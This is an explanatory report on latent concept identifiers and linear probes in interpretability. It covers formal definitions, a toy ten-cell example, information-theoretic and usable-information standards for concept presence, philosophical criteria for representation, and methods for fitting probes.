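# Latent concept identifiers: defining when a concept is present in a model's latent space and how to read it out

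## What a latent concept identifier is

A latent concept identifier is a function that takes the internal state of a machine-learning model and returns the value of a concept that people understand, such as which way an object in a video is moving or whether a statement is true. The idea belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. The most common kind of identifier is the probe, which researchers fit to labeled examples.

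### Models, layers and activations

In this report, a model is a function from an input (an image, a video, a passage of text) to an output (a label, an answer, the next word). Most current models are neural networks, which compute the output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each position in such a list is called a neuron. Users see the input to the first layer and the output of the last, but not the lists in between.

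An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a chosen layer for a given input. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as vectors and describe them geometrically. The latent space is the set of internal states the model can be in at that layer. Some writers reserve the term for the deliberately small space into which certain models compress their data. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses it more broadly, for the space at any intermediate stage of a model.

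The encoder is the part of the model from the input up to the chosen point. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give the first ten layers of an image classifier as an example. The choice of point affects which concepts can be read out. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, fitted probes at every layer of several video models, using synthetic clips of a single ball. They could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction of motion reliably only from about a third of the way through.

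A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for every token at every layer, so an identifier must specify a layer and either a token position or a rule for combining the vectors from several positions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the vectors from one layer in the middle of Google's Gemini model. Their simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each token's vector and averages these sums over the text.

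### Definition and notation

Write o for an input, l for the encoder and z = l(o) for the internal state that results. Write t(o) for the target value, meaning the value of the concept for input o according to a labeller or another trusted source. An identifier is a function c from internal states to concept values, and it is correct on o when

c(l(o)) = t(o).

The identifier receives only z, not the original video or text. Few identifiers for real networks are correct on every input, so researchers usually report the share of inputs on which the equation holds.

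*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition in different notation. It splits a model into a first part h and a second part g. It defines a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and a "concept extractor" as a function from the latent space to the same range. The extractor applied to h(x) should return approximately the concept's value for x. The paper's h corresponds to the encoder l in this report, its concept to the target t, and its extractor to the identifier c. The definition used here is a little wider because a target can take any values, such as −1 and 1, a position, or an angle.

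Researchers agree less on what counts as a "concept". In their survey, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues report one definition that requires a concept to be important for the model's decisions, but by default they use a looser one, in which a concept is a notion that natural language can describe. Under the looser definition, an identifier can correctly identify a concept that makes no difference to the model's output.

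### The blue-velocity example

The term "latent concept identifier" comes from *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a post written in 2022 under John Wentworth during a research sprint of SERI MATS, an AI alignment training programme. The post defines a latent concept as an abstract concept that changes across the training data. A relationship component takes latent concepts as input and outputs their effect on other latent concepts, using a rule that stays the same across the training data. A latent concept identifier takes a vector in a model's latent space and outputs the value of a latent concept.

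In the post's example, the world is a row of ten cells containing one red circle and two adjacent blue circles. At each timestep, the red circle moves one cell to the right, or jumps back to the leftmost cell if it is in the last one. The blue circles move together one cell left or right, and both reverse direction when one of them reaches an edge. When red and blue share a cell, only blue is visible. The position of the blue circles and the direction they are moving are latent concepts. The rules that the red circle always moves right and that the blue circles bounce off the edge are relationship components.

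The concept to be read is "blue velocity", which is 1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward. A single picture of the row usually doesn't show the direction, because the same two cells can be blue on the way to the edge and on the way back. The input o is therefore a series of consecutive pictures, and a model of this world has to track the direction internally.

The post builds two such models, both of them Bayes nets, which consist of variables and the probabilistic dependencies between them. The object-centred model has three latent variables: blue location, red location and blue velocity. The cell-by-cell model has ten, one per cell, and each takes one of six values:

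- 0: empty
- 1: red only
- 2: blue moving left
- 3: red, and blue moving left
- 4: blue moving right
- 5: red, and blue moving right

Here is the same stretch of history in both models. Cells are numbered from 0 to 9, and the left blue circle gives the pair's location.

| Timestep | Red | Blue | Object-centred state | Cell-by-cell state | Sum of the ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2 | cells 4 and 5, moving right | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 9 |
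| 4 | cell 5 | cells 7 and 8, moving right | (7, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0) | 9 |
| 6 | cell 7 | cells 7 and 8, moving left | (7, 7, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0) | 5 |

In the object-centred model, the identifier simply returns the third coordinate. This is a direct encoding, meaning that a single coordinate of the internal state holds the concept's value.

The cell-by-cell model has no single coordinate that always indicates the direction. Cell 7 indicates it at timestep 4, when it holds a 4, and at timestep 6, when it holds a 3, but not at timestep 1, when it holds a 0, which is compatible with either direction. Every other cell has the same limitation. The identifier in the post therefore uses all ten cells. It returns 1 if any cell holds a 4 or a 5, and −1 if any cell holds a 2 or a 3. This encoding is distributed, meaning that the value depends on many coordinates.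 According to the post, a decision tree or a neural network could easily learn the rule from examples. The post also gives a general formula for carrying an identifier from one model to another and tries the idea on images of shoes.

### A second rule for the same concept

"Does any cell hold a 4 or a 5?" is a string of yes-or-no questions, and it might suggest that distributed encodings call for complicated identifiers. In this case a much simpler one exists. A red circle adds 1 to the number of the cell it is in, a blue circle moving left adds 2, and a blue circle moving right adds 4, whatever else is in the cell. With one red circle and two blue ones, the ten numbers always sum to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 when blue moves left and to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 when it moves right. So "moving right if the sum is above 7" is also a correct identifier. It can even return the target values exactly:

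c(z) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀ − 7) / 2,

which is −1 for a sum of 5 and 1 for a sum of 9. This function is linear in the sense usual in this field: it multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight (here the same weight for all ten), adds up the results and shifts the total by a constant. The concept is spread over the whole state and a linear rule still reads it perfectly.

Whether the sum works depends on how the labels are numbered. Suppose labels 1 and 5 trade places, so that 5 means a red circle alone and 1 means red together with blue moving right. The model holds the same information as before, and a rule that checks for the right labels still works. But when the red circle shares a cell with a blue one, the sum is now 5 for both leftward motion (3 + 2) and rightward motion (1 + 4), so it no longer distinguishes them.

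Unequal weights do not fix this. Let u and v be the weights of the two cells that the blue circles occupy. If red is in the first cell, the weighted sum is u + 4v for rightward motion and 3u + 2v for leftward, a difference of 2(v − u). If red is in the second cell, the sums are 4u + v and 2u + 3v, a difference of 2(u − v). A single threshold can separate the two directions only if both differences are positive or both are negative, but each is the negative of the other. So no linear identifier on the ten numbers is correct after the relabelling, even though the direction can be recovered as well as before.

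### Only the states that a model reaches

Under the original numbering, one latent space has two identifiers for the same concept, and they always agree in the world as described. They can disagree if the world changes. If the row contains four blue circles, all moving left, the ten numbers sum to 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, so the sum rule returns "right", while the rule that checks for a 2 or a 3 correctly returns "left". If there is only one blue circle and it moves right, the total is 5 and the sum rule wrongly returns "left". The rule from the post also has gaps. If one blue circle moved left and another moved right, both of its conditions would hold, though it is also unclear what "blue velocity" should mean in that case.

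Two correct identifiers can disagree on almost all possible tuples. Ten cells with six possible values each give 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, tuples. The adjacent blue pair has nine possible positions, the red circle ten and the direction two, so the model can reach at most 180 of these tuples in the world as described. The condition c(l(o)) = t(o) constrains c only on the tuples the model reaches. On the remaining sixty million, c can return anything and still count as correct, because no input produces them. An identifier's correctness is therefore always relative to a set of inputs, and two identifiers that agree on that set may differ on an input outside it.

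Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because any set of labelled examples covers only a small part of their latent space. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini and found that standard designs failed to generalise to very long prompts.

### Reading a concept and explaining a computation

An identifier returns the value of a concept, but does not explain how the model arrived at that value or what the model does with it afterwards. In the ten-cell world, the relationship components describe those things, and someone who had only the sum rule would not know that the blue circles bounce. The cell-by-cell model also does not use the total that the sum rule computes, because a cell's contents at the next timestep depend on only a few other cells. So an identifier can be right every time without resembling any step of the model's own calculation.

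An identifier may also read a concept that the model does not use. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a language model that accepts video, on simple clips of one shape moving left, right, up or down. A linear probe on the model's vision encoder, which first processes the frames, recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy. Probes later in the model did nearly as well, including those at the position where it produces its answer, which averaged 95.3%. Yet when the model was asked to pick the direction from four options in shuffled order, it was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After further training on questions of this kind, its score on similar clips rose to 99.7%, so it could learn the task. Lee and colleagues conclude that the original model lacked a link between the direction it represented and the option that named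 it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the more general point that using a probe's accuracy to measure a concept's importance produces false positives, which are concepts that a probe can read but the model never relies on.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to interpretability. Reverse engineering means breaking a network into components and working out what each one does. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept and looks for the components that correspond to it. Identifiers belong to the second approach, because someone has to name the concept and supply t(o) before it can be identified. Work that starts with the components can use much the same mathematics in the opposite direction. For instance, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also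 treats a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, but holds the neuron fixed and searches a set of concepts for the one whose values best match it.

For some purposes, people want only the value. Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and extracting knowledge that a model has and its users lack. A monitor can raise an alarm at the right moments without an account of the mechanism. It can also require very little extra computation, because the model already computes its activations when it answers. Kramár and colleagues built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as a separate Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has deployed probes informed by this work in the public version of Gemini.

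## When a concept counts as present in a model

Researchers often say that a model "represents" or "encodes" a concept, but they can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the model's internal state carries information about the concept. A stronger claim is that a simple function can extract this information, and the strongest is that the model uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found all three ideas in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, and call them Levels 1, 2 and 3. They do not consider the higher levels more correct, since each level suits different research questions. But a correct identifier means something different at each level, and at Level 1 it may show nothing about the model except that the model received the input.

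### Information

The usual measure of information starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If the target t takes the value v with probability p(v), its entropy in bits is

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(t | z) is the average uncertainty about t that remains for someone who knows the internal state z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

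I(t; z) = H(t) − H(t | z).

The mutual information between t and z is 0 when they are statistically independent, and it equals H(t), the entropy of t, when z fully determines t. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) divide the mutual information by H(t) to get a score from 0 to 1 that they call sensitivity.

In the ten-cell world, suppose that every combination of blue position, red position and direction is equally likely. The direction then has an entropy of 1 bit. The full state of the cells determines the direction, so the mutual information between the two is also 1 bit. Cell 7 alone reveals the direction only when it contains a blue circle, which happens in two of the pair's nine positions, so it carries 2/9 of a bit. The separate amounts for all ten cells add up to 2 bits, twice the direction's entropy, because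 the two blue cells always reveal the same direction.

No computation on z can increase the mutual information between z and t, a rule called the data processing inequality. The activation is computed from the input, so I(t; l(o)) can't exceed I(t; o). A layer can keep or lose information about a concept, but can't add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) combines this rule with a mild assumption and concludes that the word vectors of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself.

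That conclusion shows how weak the standard is. Suppose an encoder never merges two inputs, so that different inputs always produce different states. Mathematicians call such a function injective. In principle, someone who has the state can work out which input produced it and then apply the target function to that input:

c(z) = t(l⁻¹(z)).

This identifier is correct on every input for any target function. By the information standard, the state would contain enough information to determine whether the prompt has a prime number of letters and whether the chess position it describes is a forced win for White, even if no part of the model has ever computed either.

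Language models come very close to this case. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, and proved that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
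2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, in the way that a curve in a plane has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for instance by making an attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ.
3. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of making the two prompts collide. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once.
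4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weight settings, but can't squash a region with positive volume onto a set of measure zero. So the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which took about five billion comparisons, and found none. The two closest vectors in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart, while a collision required a distance below 0.000001. Their algorithm SipIt reconstructs the prompt one token at a time, starting with the first, by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector at that position. Given the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

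The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, and von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that arguments of this kind don't cover clipping or low-precision training updates. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. An engineer could also force a collision by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. These exceptions do little to help the information standard, because a handful of colliding prompts removes very few concepts.

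A more serious problem is that the theorem already holds at initialisation. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, yet it carries full information about every function of its prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe on such a model fails, missing information is not the cause. That seems right, but it also means that mutual information can't distinguish what a model has learned from what its prompt contains.

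Correlated concepts cause a separate difficulty, which Pohl and colleagues illustrate with apples. In a variety where the red apples tend to be ripe, a brain response to colour also carries information about ripeness, so an experimenter who did not record colour would wrongly conclude that the brain was responding to ripeness. That information disappears if the experimenter compares only apples of the same colour. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the response carries about ripeness when colour is already known.

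The standard is more useful for ruling concepts out. In the ten-cell world, a single picture usually contains 0 bits of information about the direction of motion, so by the data processing inequality no encoder can recover the direction from that picture.

### Extraction by a limited reader

An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that a measure of information should depend on what the observer can compute. Their measure starts with a reader class V, the set of functions from which a researcher may choose an identifier. Here each function f in V takes the state z and returns a probability for each possible value of t. The penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the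 value that turned out to be correct, so a probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best function in the class:

H_V(t | z) = inf E[−log₂ f[z](t)], with f ranging over V.

Here E is the average over inputs, and "inf" is the lowest value that the functions in V can reach or approach. H_V(t | ∅) is the same quantity when the functions receive no state and can only give fixed probabilities. The usable information from z to t is the improvement that the state brings:

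I_V(z → t) = H_V(t | ∅) − H_V(t | z).

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, but Xu and colleagues show that for suitably limited classes V, the error in estimating V-information shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

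The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Decrypting a message does not increase its mutual information with the plans it describes, but it greatly increases what an ordinary reader can learn from the message. This fits the common view that a model's layers turn information that is hard to use into information that is easy to use.

The exclusive-or is the smallest example of the gap between the two measures. Suppose the internal state is two independent fair bits, a and b, and the concept is whether they differ.

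| a | b | Do they differ? | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

The two bits together determine the concept, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. Neither bit alone carries any information about the concept. In the ten-cell world, by contrast, the amounts of information that single cells carry add up to more than is needed to determine the concept.

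The usual linear reader computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + β and gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises with the score. Changing a from 0 to 1 should raise the score when b is 0 and lower it when b is 1, but it always changes the score by w₁. As a result, the scores of the two "yes" states have the same sum as the scores of the two "no" states, w₁ + w₂ + 2β. The penalty is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average never lowers the average penalty, and the best choice is a score of 0 for all four states. Every probability is then 1/2 and the average penalty is 1 bit, the same as without the state, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

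That zero depends on the definition of "linear". The rule "yes if a + b is at least 1" also separates the states with a straight line, and it is right in three cases out of four. Suppose the class contains functions that apply such a threshold and then assign any probability to "yes" on each side of it. The best of them gives "yes" a probability of 0 when both bits are 0 and 2/3 otherwise. Its average penalty is about 0.69 bits, so the usable information is 0.31 bits instead of 0. A report of 75% accuracy and a report of 0 bits may therefore describe the same state.

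If a later layer computes the product ab and passes it on with a and b, the concept becomes a linear function of these three values, since a + b − 2ab is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The usual linear reader can now recover the full bit, although the mutual information has not changed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about highly nonlinear encodings in general, which can have high mutual information but low usable information.

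### Choosing the reader class

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) compares several principles for choosing a reader class. Under the maximum information principle, a probe should be as complex as it needs to be to extract all the information, which makes mutual information the measure again. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accordingly argues that probing a representation is no different from learning the task, so one should always use the best probe available. Another principle measures how easy the information is to extract. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* itself proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component of the model that would receive the information, so that it measures how much that component could use.

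For the exclusive-or, this proposal gives different answers at different places in a network. Many networks contain units that output max(0, x), and two of these are enough to compute the concept:

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1).

The concept is available to the next component if that component contains such units. It is not available if a and b appear in the final vector of a language model, because only a linear map to the scores of the possible next tokens remains, so the appropriate class is linear.

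The proposal has the advantage of basing the reader class on a fact about the model instead of on the researcher's habits. It works best for one component at a time. If the probe has to match all the remaining layers, of which a large model can have dozens, the class becomes very large and the standard again approaches mutual information. The principle also concerns what a component could compute with suitable weights, which may differ from what it computes with its trained weights.

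Baker and colleagues describe linear decoding as a common stand-in for what the next layer or brain area can read, but they give reasons to doubt it. Single neurons in the brain can perform nonlinear operations, so the class of linear decoders may be too small. It may also be too large, because connections between neurons are sparse and a real neuron can't combine signals from every cell in arbitrary proportions. In their retina example, signals from the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, in a form that the person's own visual system can decode but a linear decoder can't. One could therefore count the retina as representing the object for that person but not for an outside observer.

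For some purposes, the model's later layers don't matter. The designer of a brain-computer interface needs signals that the interface can decode, whether or not the brain uses them. Similarly, the sensible reader class for a safety monitor is whatever the monitor has the computing power to run. No single reader class seems to suit every purpose, so the claim "the concept is readable at layer 12" is incomplete until it specifies the class. Specifying the class still doesn't show how much of the concept the probe computed itself, which researchers estimate with control tasks and description length.

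### Use

A probe can identify a concept correctly because the model computed the concept or because the probe did. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain the difference with Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes on its activations could tell whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might recover only the list of moves from the activations, which given injectivity is almost always possible, then learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from the moves. To check whether the model itself represents the board, one can change the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model's next move fits the altered board.

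Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

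The third criterion is needed because mutual information alone cannot distinguish a correct response from a mistake. Baker and colleagues consider a brain area that responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. If carrying information were enough, the area would be a perfectly accurate detector of things that are either faces or such outlets. We can call its response to an outlet an error only if we assume that its function is to detect faces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to a small circuit that compares items. One part tracks whether two items are the same, and the circuit needs this value to produce the right output. When this part treats two different items as the same, the misrepresentation helps explain why the output is wrong.

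Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third criterion. Harding includes it so that representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman replies that a driver with an accurate map of Toronto will still get lost if they systematically hold it the wrong way round, while a map that is right only about the highways will work for someone who stays on them. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because having a map should help to explain all of a person's journeys through the city. Yetman's own conditions are that the state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman proposes these as jointly sufficient and takes no position on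 whether they are necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the third criterion, as redundant for its purposes.

Yetman's examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. But a counterexample to Harding's criterion would have to be a representation that is incapable of error, and the examples don't include one. The faulty map of Toronto, for instance, misrepresents the side streets, so it satisfies the criterion. Yetman also suggests knowledge as a candidate, since it can't be false by definition, but it is hard to see which vector in a network would have that property.

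Misrepresentation also creates a problem for the definition of a correct identifier. Suppose the cell-by-cell model mistakenly marks the blue circles as moving right when they are moving left, and therefore predicts the wrong cell. An identifier that returns "right" describes the model's state accurately, but the definition counts it as incorrect because c(l(o)) differs from t(o). This identifier would be more useful for catching the model's mistakes than one that returned the true direction.

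Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a shorter, two-part test. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). Freiesleben finds that single units often coactivate only weakly with the concepts researchers assign to them and do not share their functional role. The coactivation condition suits concepts that switch a unit on, but it suits the exclusive-or less well, because each bit is on half the time whether or not the two differ, and the state (1, 1) has the most activity although the concept is absent.

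Experiments can test whether a model uses a concept that a probe can extract. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made synthetic images in 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. They counted a concept as present in a network's output vector if a linear probe could detect it. The networks did well on several requirements, including that removing one concept should leave the others intact. But removing a concept did not reduce performance to chance on the classes that depend on it, as it should have. This may be partly because the method removed only linear information, and in the main results only the most prominent direction, so the concept may have survived elsewhere in the vector. LLaVA-Video is a clearer case of a model that holds a concept in a simple format and does not use it, since probes could read a direction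 from its activations that the model failed to name.

Use is not simply extraction with an extra condition, because we can know that a system uses some activity without knowing what the activity represents. Baker and colleagues point out that scientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its attacks on prey, and still debate what the activity there represents and in what format. Use also doesn't have to show in behaviour, since working memory may hold something that never becomes relevant. Causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network implements a simpler causal model, makes use more precise, but it too is provably trivial if the reader class is unrestricted.

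### Three definitions of a concept

None of these standards defines what a concept is. At least three formal definitions exist, and they differ on which concepts can be present in a model at all.

The first definition, used by Kůr and colleagues, treats a concept as a function on inputs. The concept exists independently of any model, and whether it is present depends on the encoder and the reader class. Any function qualifies, including whether the input has a prime number of letters, so an injective encoder contains every concept unless the readers are limited. In their framework, any function from the latent space to numbers between 0 and 1 also defines a concept on inputs, even if people have no name for it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) adds a link to language by defining a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects.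 The objects must be exactly those for which all the sentences are true, and the sentences must be exactly those that are true of all the objects. For example, "red" paired with all the red objects is a concept, but "red" paired with only some of them is not. When it is uncertain whether an object belongs, the paper replaces membership with a probability.

The second definition treats a concept as a hidden variable in the process that produced the data. This is the usual view in causal representation learning, which tries to recover the true factors behind data. The definition fits blue velocity well, because the direction of motion helps determine the next picture. Having a prime number of letters no longer qualifies, unless the writer took the letter count into account. The direction of motion has a true value even when the model receives only one picture and the direction can't be computed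 from it. So presence can be a matter of degree, and a model may carry only part of the information about a concept because its input contained only part.

The data may not determine what the hidden variables are. One could describe the blue circles by their location and velocity, or by their current and next locations, and generate the same pictures either way. Velocity is a variable in the first description and a difference between two variables in the second. Researchers therefore ask whether the hidden variables are identifiable, meaning that every model that fits the data has the same ones up to simple transformations. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that most guarantees of identifiability require at least as many environments (datasets collected under different conditions) as there are hidden dimensions.

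Rajendran and colleagues propose a third definition, which places the concept in the latent space. They assume that each observation x has a latent vector Z, and define a simple concept as a vector a in the same space. An observation has the concept with value b if

⟨a, Z⟩ = b,

where the brackets stand for the dot product. If the concept is redness and b is its intensity, all images with the same intensity of red lie on one flat slice of the space, and other intensities give parallel slices. Concepts with several dimensions use a matrix in place of the vector. Rajendran and colleagues do not claim that Z contains the true causes of the data, and they try to recover only the concepts of interest. In return they need much less data: under mild assumptions, n + 2 environments are enough for n simple concepts.

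Under this definition, only what a linear reader can extract counts as a concept. Whether the bits differ is not a concept in the space of (a, b), but it is one in the space of (a, b, ab). Any direction also counts, even if it corresponds to nothing that a person could describe. Transforming every latent vector by an invertible matrix leaves the set of concepts unchanged, because a matching change to the vector a gives the same values as before. Swapping the labels 1 and 5 in the ten-cell world is also reversible, but it is not linear. After the swap, the direction of motion is still a function of the input and still a hidden variable in the world that produced the pictures, but it is no longer a concept in the latent space.

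## Fitting an identifier to labelled examples

A concept may correspond to a single vector in a network's latent space, but nobody knows that vector in advance. Researchers estimate it by fitting a linear probe to labelled examples.

### The procedure

Suppose we want to know whether a language model is processing French or Spanish. Fitting a probe takes six steps:

1. Choose the concept's values, for example t(o) = 1 for Spanish and 0 for French.
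2. Collect inputs with each value. The two groups should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. If the French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe can learn to rely on gender, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.
3. Choose a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice, because in most language models only its vector can depend on the whole text. Researchers often repeat the fit at several layers.
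4. Run the model on every input and record the activation z = l(o). The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Fit a reading direction w, so that the score w·z tends to be higher for inputs with the value 1.
6. Choose a threshold τ, using examples that played no part in the fit. The identifier returns 1 if w·z is above τ and 0 otherwise. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more cases.

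Step 5 needs a formula. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the inputs with the values 1 and 0. Three methods are common:

- Difference of class means: w = μ₁ − μ₀.
- Linear discriminant analysis: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how the coordinates vary together among inputs with the same concept value.
- Logistic regression: give each input the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + β)) of having the value 1, then choose w and β to minimise the sum of −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p) over all the examples.

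For the first two, the natural threshold is the score halfway between the class means, if both values are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad.

The methods can give very different directions. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a case with two coordinates in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and both classes have variances of 1.02 in the first coordinate and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The difference of means points along (1, 0) because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes. Linear discriminant analysis gives (1, 2), which weights the second coordinate twice as heavily as the first.

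The second coordinate helps because it contains some of the same noise as the first, with the opposite sign. Adding twice the second coordinate to the first leaves the gap between the class means at 3 but lowers the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42. If both classes follow a normal distribution, the error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%. Logistic regression then also arrives at (1, 2), given enough data.

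Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis give different boundaries when some examples lie far from the rest. Suppose the activations are 0, 1 and 2 for inputs without the concept, and 3, 4 and 32 for inputs with it. The class means are 1 and 13, so linear discriminant analysis puts the boundary halfway between them, at 7, and misclassifies the 3 and the 4. Logistic regression puts the boundary between 2 and 3, because an example far out on the correct side adds almost nothing to its loss.

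Activations usually have thousands of coordinates, and researchers may have only a few hundred examples. The covariance matrix Σ then has no inverse. Logistic regression has a similar problem, since some direction separates the examples perfectly and the weights can grow without limit. Researchers usually fix the first problem by adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ and the second by penalising large weights. As either fix gets stronger, w turns towards the plain difference of class means.

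Linear discriminant analysis dates from the 1930s, long before its use on neural networks. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2017). A year later, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. A user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector is w, the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues then measured how much the network's score for a class such as "zebra" changes when the activation moves slightly along this vector. They therefore used one vector both to detect stripes and to add them, although these tasks can require different vectors.

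### When a linear reader beats a constant guess

A fitting method returns a direction for any set of labels, even random ones, so the direction may not be useful. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, shows that a linear reader can achieve a lower average penalty than the best constant guess if and only if the class means differ.

Suppose first that both classes have the same mean activation. The score is linear, so the average score in each class is the score of that mean, and it is the same for both classes. The penalty is a convex function of the score, so within each class the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty for the average score (Jensen's inequality). Guessing that average score for every example would therefore do at least as well.

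Now suppose that the means differ. Start from the best constant guess, where w = 0, and let q be the share of inputs with the concept. The slope of logistic regression's average penalty with respect to w is

−q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is not zero, so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the penalty.

In the exclusive-or example, the states in which the bits differ have the same mean, (½, ½), as the states in which they match, which is why the usual linear reader could extract 0 bits. In the ten-cell world with labels 1 and 5 swapped, no linear identifier is correct on all states, but the class means differ. If the red circle is equally likely to be in any cell, a cell with a blue circle holds 3.7 on average when blue moves right and 2.1 when it moves left. A linear reader can therefore beat a constant guess. The rule "right if the sum is above 11" is correct for 90% of the states and fails only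 when blue moves right and shares a cell with red.

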